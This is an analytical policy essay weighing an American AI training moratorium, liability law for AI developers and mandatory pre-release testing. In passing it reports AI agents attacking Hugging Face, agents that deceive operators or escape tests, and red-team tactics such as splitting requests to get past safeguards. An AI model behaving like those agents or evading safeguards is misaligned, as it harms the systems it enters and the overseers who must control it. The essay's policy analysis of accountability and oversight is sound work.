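An American training halt would more likely slow Chinese developers than speed them up. To speed them up, it would have to give them something they lack, most obviously chips, since American companies would buy fewer and suppliers would look for other customers. But the Moratorium Act's export ban would cover most of the places where Chinese companies now rent American chips. Smuggling would remain, and it is substantial. Anthropic's paper cites a case in which prosecutors accused three people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Engineers and investors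 might also move to China, or Beijing might decide to spend more. But Chinese developers would have less to copy, as the AI Futures Project argues. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls such copying "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. It includes distillation, and also buying training data cheaply months after American companies paid full price for it. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

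The claim that China would gain on the United States requires much less to be true. China only has to slow down less than the United States does, and if the United States halts training completely, any Chinese progress is enough. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, as saying that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", and he probably had this claim in mind.

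A construction freeze would let China gain more gradually. Lacalle cites a Chinese ministry's figure that the country's AI computing capacity grew by 146% in a year, to about 2.5 times its previous level. If American developers' compute stayed fixed and their Chinese rivals' kept growing at that rate, a 16-fold gap would close in just over three years. China probably could not sustain that rate, because it would need chips that the export controls are meant to deny it. If its compute doubled each year instead, the gap would take four years to close.

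Whether China would reach a dangerous capability first depends on how long the training halt lasts. Suppose the capability is 12 months of work beyond today's best American models and China is 7 months behind. The months in the table start when the halt begins and exclude the time needed to restart. In the last column, Chinese developers are assumed to move at half speed during the halt because they have less to copy.

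| Length of American halt | United States gets there | China, at its usual speed | China, at half speed during the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 12 | month 19 | – |
| 6 months | month 18 | month 19 | month 22 |
| 12 months | month 24 | month 19 | month 25 |
| No end | never | month 19 | month 38 |

In the six-month case, China gains on the United States but does not speed up or finish first. In a 12-month halt, the United States loses first place if China keeps its usual speed and narrowly holds it if China slows to half. The half-speed column is optimistic for a short halt, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up with them. ChinaTalk nonetheless concludes with fair confidence that American companies could accept limits on their compute or methods and stay ahead. But it studied slowdowns of that kind, and its conclusion does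 not extend to an indefinite halt.

A moratorium would therefore probably let China gain ground, as Warner said, but it probably would not make Chinese developers speed up, if that is what he meant. His remark also doesn't apply to capabilities that American models already have. A halt now would not change the fact that an American company built the first model able to find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own.

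The table also shows that when the capability first arrives is a separate concern from who gets it first. An endless halt delays its arrival from month 12 to month 19 or later. That gains at least seven months for someone who thinks any developer would lose control of such a system, but it prevents the outcome wanted by someone who thinks an American company would handle it safely and a Chinese one would not.

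### Leaving AI to less careful developers

Some people who take the risk of catastrophe very seriously oppose a unilateral halt, including Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among AI safety researchers. This autumn he coined the name SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for a view he rejects. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the view is that worried employees should resign, worried companies should stop, and worried countries should restrict AI even if their rivals continue.

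Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most worried about safety (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). If both fail, he wants those companies to build the most powerful systems well before anyone else, use their lead to make the systems safer, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them.

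Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, explains why a lead would help. Precautions such as closer monitoring during training, or stopping when something looks wrong, require money and time, so a company can take them only if its rivals are some way behind. If the leaders stopped, companies that took bigger risks would catch up, and everyone would then be less able to take precautions. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so in his view a halt now would use up the lead before it is needed. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, although Decker says this did not affect his views.

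Decker is writing about companies that stop voluntarily. A national halt would bind careful and careless American companies alike, so only foreign ones could catch up. Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are less careful. Anthropic's paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites an American government test in which a common method of getting round safeguards made a DeepSeek model comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse, especially because Chinese companies often publish their models' parameters. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

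A halt could also weaken cyber defence. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, according to the company. A training halt would leave defenders with the models they already had while foreign attackers' models improved. A construction freeze would limit how many copies of a model defenders could run. Both effects would start small and grow as the halt continued. But a better hacking model also helps attackers until someone repairs the flaws it finds, so the balance depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders can install repairs.

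The drawbacks of a moratorium appear at once, but nobody can point to the catastrophe it prevented. If voters lost patience after a year without a disaster, Congress might find it harder to impose limits on more dangerous models later. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Shapira in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* that she would rather build a "speed dial" than a pause button. With a dial, a government could start with mild limits and tighten them as the danger grew.

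Alexander's critics doubt that the careful companies would use their lead as he hopes. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Alexander's fallback plan with that of open nationalists who want America to dominate AI. He finds Alexander's tone far wiser but thinks the two plans amount to the same thing, because both have the "good guys" build dangerous AI as fast as they can. Unlike the nationalists, Alexander wants the leader to stop and work on safety once it has built such AI. But no law would make it do so, and Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Alexander's plan would be much more convincing if the government could force the leader to use its lead for safety work, which is roughly the purpose of the AI Futures Project's limits on compute.

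Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that people in the field worry far too much about restricting AI more than necessary. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little, and thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go a very long time without restarting it. This is a good answer to people who fear losing AI's benefits, but it does not address Alexander and Decker's concern that a badly designed halt could make a catastrophe more likely.

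### What a country could still offer

A government that wants a mutual pause needs its rival to agree. Anthropic's paper argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead, and that such a lead also gives it leverage on trade and other matters. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, similarly expects the country that supplies the most compute worldwide to have great influence over the rules for using it. If the United States stopped first, it would already have made its main concession, and China could benefit without giving anything in return.

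Whether stopping alone would help or hurt the chances of an agreement depends on what China wants most. If China most wants the United States to stop while it continues, a unilateral American halt gives it that outcome and leaves it no reason to negotiate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if the United States has the matching preference. But China may most want both countries to stop, and continue only because it expects the United States to race ahead. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In that case, an American halt removes China's reason to continue, and stopping first could bring about an agreement.

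People who favour stopping first are betting on the second case, or hope that a halt would show China that the danger is real. A halt is more convincing than talk about safety because the country that stops gives up something valuable, whereas a government that only wanted to slow its rival could also talk about safety. This matters because China already suspects American motives. In September the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published Qi's report that Chinese experts saw both American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as attempts to contain China. The experts were responding to proposals, and an actual halt might have impressed them more. But they would probably find the Moratorium Act hard to interpret, because it combines a sacrifice at home with a wider ban on chip exports.

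The Act would also give American negotiators less to trade than a better-designed halt could. Only domestic legislation could end the freeze, so a president could not threaten to resume construction next month or promise to extend the freeze in return for Chinese restraint. A halt with a fixed end date, renewable if China also halted, would be a better offer. The export ban gives other countries one incentive to pass comparable laws, because those that did would be exempt. The incentive is weak for China, since the older controls on advanced chips would still apply.

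### Jobs, taxes and services

The economic objection applies whatever China does. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Associated Press that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs, cut local tax revenue by billions of dollars, limit internet capacity and raise costs for families and small businesses.

The jobs figure is plausible as a count of the people affected. Former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad, in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), cite The Economist's finding that data-centre construction has helped create hundreds of thousands of jobs since 2023. Many of the installation and maintenance jobs pay about 40% more than similar work elsewhere. But "eliminate" overstates the loss, because existing data centres would keep their staff and some electricians would move to other building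 projects. Many of those who moved would earn less, and towns with a half-finished site and little other construction would do worst.

The tax claim also needs correcting, because most of the loss from a freeze would be revenue that towns expected from new sites, less any tax breaks they had promised to attract them. Existing data centres would still pay taxes, although revenue from taxes on servers would fall as the equipment aged and nobody replaced it.

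Telehealth, banking and online shopping would continue in the buildings that house them now, but growth would be difficult. The bill's definition covers some sites that have nothing to do with AI, and demand for AI itself is rising quickly. With supply fixed, prices would rise until some customers stopped buying. Companies that already own large data centres could charge more for them, so a freeze might increase profits at some of the firms Sanders wants to restrain.

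By Lacalle's count, local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of American projects in the first half of 2026, a year in which companies plan to spend $690 to $725 billion on AI infrastructure. The first figure overstates the damage so far, because delayed projects may still be built, but a national freeze would stop far more. He blames high electricity bills on a shortage of supply, which suggests building more power stations. The GRID Act, which Josh Hawley cosponsored in February with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would instead make data centres bring their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

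## How liability would restrain developers

Liability would leave data centres running and let companies decide what to train, but it would make them pay if their systems hurt someone. Josh Hawley supports both this approach and a data-centre moratorium. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if AI companies knew they would be liable for what their agents did, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to training them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

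Liability would make developers pay more attention to risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. Each layer of monitoring costs $20 million and halves the remaining risk. The first layer reduces the expected harm by $50 million, the second by $25 million and the third by $12.5 million. A developer liable for all the harm would buy two layers, because the third would cost more than it saved.

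The developer still expects to pay $25 million for the remaining risk, on top of the $40 million it spent on monitoring. If it expects to earn less than $65 million from the model, it is better off not releasing it. Liability can therefore prevent a release, but the company makes that decision, usually with better information than a regulator has. The government does not need to choose a compute threshold or decide which precautions are worthwhile.

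Liability works less well when the company underestimates the risk, because the company acts on its own estimate. If it believes the chance of harm is 0.1%, it expects the first layer to save only $5 million and buys no monitoring. Liability therefore restrains an overconfident developer less than a worried one, while a pause or mandatory test restrains both equally.

### What an injured party must prove

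Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents. In *Panel* (Keith, 2026), an account of a congressional discussion in October, the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke says a claimant generally needs to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. In the example above, a court would ask whether the developer should have bought the two layers of monitoring. If it had bought them, it would owe nothing, and the victims would bear the remaining $25 million of expected harm. The developer would then have less reason to give up a model that was barely worth the risk.

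The claimant also has to identify a precaution the company failed to take. A court can probably judge whether a company monitored its agents. But a choice of training data or method may have raised the risk just as much, and to show that, a claimant would need the company's internal records and experts who could interpret them.

In a product liability case, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. For design defects, many American courts also require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. An engineer can propose a stronger fuel tank for a car, but nobody can identify the parameters that made a model break into a network and replace them with better ones. The claimant could argue that the developer should have trained the model differently, but the developer would reply that this would have produced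 a different and less useful model.

It is also somewhat unclear whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, says courts have had inconsistent results when applying rules written for tangible goods to AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court decided that a chatbot app could count as a product and let the claim proceed.

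Strict liability for dangerous activities requires the least proof. If rubble from blasting hits you, the blaster has to compensate you even if he was careful, because careful blasting is still dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, has a second model bill that applies this rule only when a frontier model causes catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Under the bill, victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own.

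| Rule | What the claimant must prove | The developer's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the harm | It took reasonable care |
| Product liability for a bad design | The model was defective, often compared with a safer design, and the defect caused the harm | No reasonable safer design existed, or a customer altered the model |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The developer's model caused the harm | Something else caused it |

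The choice of rule would matter a great deal in a lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face. Under negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had isolated or monitored its agents badly or reacted too slowly, which are the failings that Keith's panel discussed. Strict liability would not require proof of any such failing, and OpenAI has already acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack. Product liability fits the case poorly. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that the attack was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so there had been no sale.

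### Why ordinary damages fail for a catastrophe

Each of these rules deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is 1/10,000 of that amount, or $10 million. It would refuse to spend $20 million to remove the risk completely, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worse for smaller companies, since a developer worth $1 billion would expect to lose only $100,000.

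In the worst cases, there may also be nobody to bring the lawsuit or no working court to hear it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 paper that sets out his main proposal, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages do not account for most of that harm.

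Causation is also harder to prove when someone misuses a model to cause a catastrophe. If a terrorist uses a model's instructions to spread a pathogen, the developer will say that the terrorist caused the deaths. Courts do sometimes hold a business responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, such as a landlord who leaves the locks broken in a building where burglaries are common. The victims' families would still have to show that the terrorist could not have learned the same things from a textbook or a rival's chatbot. LawAI, a legal research institute, told the Senate that existing law will not do enough to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

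Some politicians would weaken liability further. Under a "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum, developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Liability would then do almost nothing to prevent catastrophic misuse, although it could still deter accidents and loss of control.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil wants courts to award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking a catastrophe too large to insure. Defendants pay these damages on top of compensation, normally as punishment for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to make developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

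In the example, the developer expects to lose $10 million from a risk that should cost it $1 billion, so $990 million is missing. Suppose the same model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident, for which the developer can pay. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion after that accident would have an expected cost of $990 million, which fills the gap exactly. In general:

punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × (harm in the catastrophe − what the developer can pay) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

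The formula only works if the developer can afford the resulting damages. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 100 chance, the damages would be $99 billion, nearly everything the company has. If the chance were lower, the developer could not pay in full for the smaller accident either, and the judgment-proof problem would return. With these figures, the smaller accident has to be at least about 100 times as likely as the catastrophe.

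A court would need to know all four quantities, but it could determine only the developer's wealth with any confidence. Its estimate of the chance of catastrophe would come from experts who disagree enormously. Damages would be $990 million if the court chose 1 in 100,000, $9.9 billion if it chose 1 in 10,000, and $99 billion if it chose 1 in 1,000. Juries already estimate uncertain things, such as what an injured child would have earned, but they base those estimates on records of what other people earned, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

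The court would also have to decide whether the two risks have the same cause. A chatbot giving someone bad medical advice is little evidence of whether its developer will lose control of a future model. Weil would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. The July attack probably meets this condition for loss of control, because better isolation and monitoring would also make a more serious escape less likely. These measures would do little to stop a customer from designing a pathogen.

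In an online discussion of the proposal, Weil acknowledges a further danger, that companies might eliminate the warning cases without doing much about the catastrophe. In the example, a developer that halved the chance of the smaller accident would save $495 million in expected punitive damages, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. A court that knew the new odds could cancel this saving by doubling the award to $19.8 billion, but the developer would have a strong incentive to hide how it had achieved the improvement. The court must also be able to recognise real safety work and reduce the award for it, or the developer will gain little from doing it.

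American law would have to change before courts could do this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his paper, identifies two obstacles, which are that current law requires provable negligence and strictly limits punitive damages. A statute could remove the first obstacle, but the second is partly constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident caused $100 million of harm, punitive damages of $9.9 billion would be 99 times the compensation. A legislature could try to avoid this limit by calling the payment a charge for risk, but the defendant would appeal.

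Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung criticise relying so heavily on the courts. They see liability as a "gap-filler", useful mainly until proper regulation of frontier AI is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He considers his proposals controversial, but says most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals could pass.

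The disagreement depends largely on whether smaller accidents will precede a catastrophe. Several agent incidents occurred in 2026, so courts may well hear enough early cases to deter careless handling of agents. A biological attack could be different, because the first successful one might itself be the catastrophe, leaving courts no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk. Liability also gives a developer no reason to change course if it expects to have won or failed before any judgment arrives. For these risks, Weil's critics seem to have the better argument.

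### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to buy insurance. This would guarantee some money for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge more for dangerous models. Developers would then pay for the risk every year, before anything goes wrong. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's full framework, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

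Keith's panel discussed a version based on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. The law requires the operator of a large American nuclear plant to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do for the victims. For a serious accident, operators also have to give up most of their usual legal defences, so in practice they face something close to strict liability.

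Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. That would be valuable in AI, where companies know more about each other's methods than the government does. But the nuclear law's limit on liability would weaken deterrence for the largest AI accidents. If the law capped the whole industry's payments for AI at $16 billion, the 1 in 10,000 risk in the example would cost all the developers together $1.6 million in expected payments, compared with $10 million for a single developer worth $100 billion under the ordinary rules. Copying the nuclear law exactly would still make compensation more certain for medium-sized accidents.

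Congress accepted the liability cap because nobody would build nuclear plants without it. AI companies have developed AI without one, so a government could require the insurance and the shared fund without the cap.

Insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a company's general liability policy does not pay for injuries or property damage that arise from the technology. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for some of the policies it sells to cover directors and professionals. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but in amounts far too small to pay for a catastrophe.

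If Congress required developers to carry more insurance than anyone would sell, the requirement would halt frontier development even if the law were not presented as a pause. Some supporters would welcome that result. Others would want the government to act as the insurer of last resort, in which case officials would have to price the risk themselves.

### The first lawsuits over rogue agents

Two lawsuits over this year's events were under way by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. In the first, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. In its defence, OpenAI cites its published technical report, its slowdown of development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its standards.

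Florida's attorney general has brought the second case, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court order that would, among other things, bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The order would make outside approval compulsory for OpenAI and halt its training until it obtained that approval. A lawsuit can therefore have the same effect as mandatory testing or a pause, although a single state court is an odd place to make that decision for the country.

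Neither plaintiff is a company whose systems the agents entered, such as Hugging Face. Such a company would have the clearest injury, but it may prefer to settle privately or keep a good commercial relationship with OpenAI. Even when the law is clear, liability can fail to deter if those with the best claims do not sue.

The law is not clear here. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only against someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Dickinson Wright expects plaintiffs to claim negligence instead. It notes that courts generally treat a computer program as its user's tool, so a company cannot simply blame the agent.

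The same firm describes a major AI provider that has changed its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An injured stranger who never signed the contract can still sue the provider, but the clause can let the provider recover from its customer any damages it pays. A provider that can do this has less reason to make its product safe.

### What Congress has proposed

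The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, is the most detailed of the liability bills. A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings or broke an express promise about the product, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In the last case, the developer would have to pay even if it took "all possible care".

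The bill makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who alleges a defective design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The court may infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what was wrong. The definition of a design covers unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer would struggle to argue that an unplanned hacking ability was not part of the design. A defect claim also covers foreseeable misuse, which would help the victims of an attack by a criminal customer.

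A company that deploys someone else's model would bear the developer's liability if it substantially altered or deliberately misused the model. It would also bear that liability if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, so victims would have a second source of compensation. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

The bill fits ordinary consumer harm better than the July attack. A claimant must show that a defect existed when the developer sold or distributed the product, but the agents' main model was for internal use. The bill also lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, but not companies, although its headings refer to harm to businesses. Congress would have to correct both points for the law to cover attacks like this one. Timing would be less of a problem because, according to the Senate Judiciary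 Committee, the Act would apply to any lawsuit that began after it became law, even if the harm had occurred earlier.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products. This objection is somewhat persuasive for harms such as emotional distress, which the bill also covers. Such harms could lead to many small claims, and a developer might then spend more on avoiding upsetting conversations than on preventing a rare disaster. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes very similar liability rules in a draft that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March.

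Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop them.

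This would largely solve the problem of intent, because a prosecutor would no longer need to show that anyone at the company wanted the attack. A frontier developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents can hack, since it tests them for this. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, so for developers the bill is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The bill's criminal penalties also help with the judgment-proof problem. Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison, and a company's bankruptcy would not protect them. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an attack with a pathogen or a chemical weapon.

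Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Crowell & Moring group it with the Hawley–Murphy bill as a way to sue over hacking by AI agents. Letting third parties sue matters because the victims of a rogue agent are often people who never bought or used it.

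John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader Senate bill that would create a duty of care for the most advanced developers. In mid-September, before the senators had published any text, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that these developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

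How a duty of care restrains a company depends on who can enforce it. If victims can sue, it works like negligence. If only the commerce secretary can act, it is closer to regulation. The secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but one who disliked regulation could ignore the duty. The draft bill would also override state AI laws. If these included state liability rules, victims who had no federal right to sue under the bill could have fewer ways to hold developers liable than they have now, despite the new duty.

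None of these proposals is law. Like the Moratorium Act, the introduced bills will expire when this Congress ends unless it passes them, but sponsors can reintroduce them. Support for AI liability rules extends beyond trial lawyers and critics of the industry. Lau and colleagues report that in November, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for such rules.

States could act without Congress. A New Jersey bill introduced in October would make chatbot providers pay for injuries to their users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, according to Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. The bill had passed one committee by late October. Since it protects only users, it would not help a hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent.

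### Europe's new product rules

The European Union considered two liability laws and adopted one. The other, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among the governments and the European Parliament.

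The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so the American argument about whether an AI model is a product will not arise there. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. If a case is so technical that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court can presume that point, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

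The directive still leaves large gaps for frontier AI. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. A European company in Hugging Face's position would have to claim under national law, and the withdrawn directive would have helped it do so. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of frontier models often find abilities they did not expect, so they would probably use this defence often.

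### Safety certificates as a defence

An early version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given developers some protection from liability. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could have used a model's certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. California did not enact that version.

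The idea would let developers know in advance whether they have done enough, which they want, and it could persuade some of them to accept inspections that no law required. But developers would pay the certifiers and could choose the most lenient one. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer that broke a safety rule would automatically have a defective product with respect to that risk, but obeying the rule would only count in its favour, and a court could still find a defect. This keeps some pressure on developers to deal with dangers that the official tests missed. Under the early version of SB 813, that pressure would have largely disappeared once a model was certified, and the public's protection would have depended on how good the tests were.

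## How mandatory testing before release would work

Under current federal law, an American developer tests its own frontier model, decides what the results mean and chooses when to release it. Mandatory testing would transfer at least one of these jobs to the government. The proposals differ mainly in which job that would be and in what happens if the government doesn't finish in time.

### One model, from threat to decision

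Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to sell access to it. The regulator worries that someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience could use the model to make a dangerous pathogen.

The testers begin by writing down who the attacker is, what harm they intend and which step stops them today. If the hardest step is growing a pathogen, a model that can only recite facts about it doesn't help much. The testers also need to know what the attacker could do with a search engine and a library. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes this comparison in its definition of a catastrophic risk. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available and the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

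Next the testers measure what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, because otherwise a refusal could hide an ability. They usually start with expert questions that a computer can score, then move on to longer tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. In the most convincing test, they randomly assign volunteers to work with either the model or only the internet, and compare how many in each group complete the task.

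Such experiments have to be large to show whether the model helped. Suppose 10% of the internet group and 25% of the model group succeed. With 20 people in each group, that is two successes against five, a difference that could easily be luck. With 200 in each, it is 20 against 50, which is almost certainly not luck. A regulator could hardly recruit 400 people and supervise weeks of laboratory work within a 30-day review, so it would have to rely mostly on quicker tests.

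The testers then switch the safeguards back on and try to get the same help. They disguise requests, split them into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. They record how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and whether the same trick works on many questions or only one. This stage matters little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards, so the release decision must depend almost entirely on the capability tests.

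The last step is to compare the results with a capability threshold. A model below the threshold can go on sale. If the model is above it but the safeguards held, the developer might release it with extra monitoring, or only to customers it has checked. If the safeguards failed, the developer holds the model back, fixes the safeguards and tests again. The threshold needs to be set before the results arrive, because a company with a launch date will be tempted to find reasons to accept a bad result.

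Setting the threshold is a political choice as well as a technical one. The test under the FRONTIER Act would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. By that standard, a model worth $50 billion to society could pass despite a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, because the expected harm is only $10 billion, but many people would not accept that risk.

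### Who tests, and what they can see

Testers with only a customer's access often cannot tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. Giving them a version without safeguards mostly solves this problem. Letting them train the model further is better still, because a little training can bring out an ability that testers missed by asking ordinary questions. Company records also help by showing what employees have already seen the model do.

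Several bills would provide more access than customers have. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would include access to detailed information about a model's training and architecture. The FRONTIER Act would let private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department examine unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

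There is more dispute over whether officials or private organisations should do the testing. A tester may need classified knowledge to recognise a correct answer about nerve agents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers, as MeriTalk reported in November. An aide to Senate Commerce Committee Democrats suggested dividing the work. National security experts would test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might handle agents that deceive their operators or escape from tests, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

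The government may be able to start testing sooner than private firms. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no independent private market for checking frontier models exists yet. The group proposes that the government do the testing first and gradually hand it over if good private firms appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that government testing could also be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

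The FRONTIER Act still relies on private verifiers, but it is designed to avoid the leniency that threatened California's early certificate plan. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. These rules would discourage leniency, but the developer would still choose and hire its verifier, and in the worst cases the verifier would lose its licence only after the harm had occurred.

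### Voluntary and compulsory reviews

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is the main federal arrangement for reviewing models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A model above a certain level of capability becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access.

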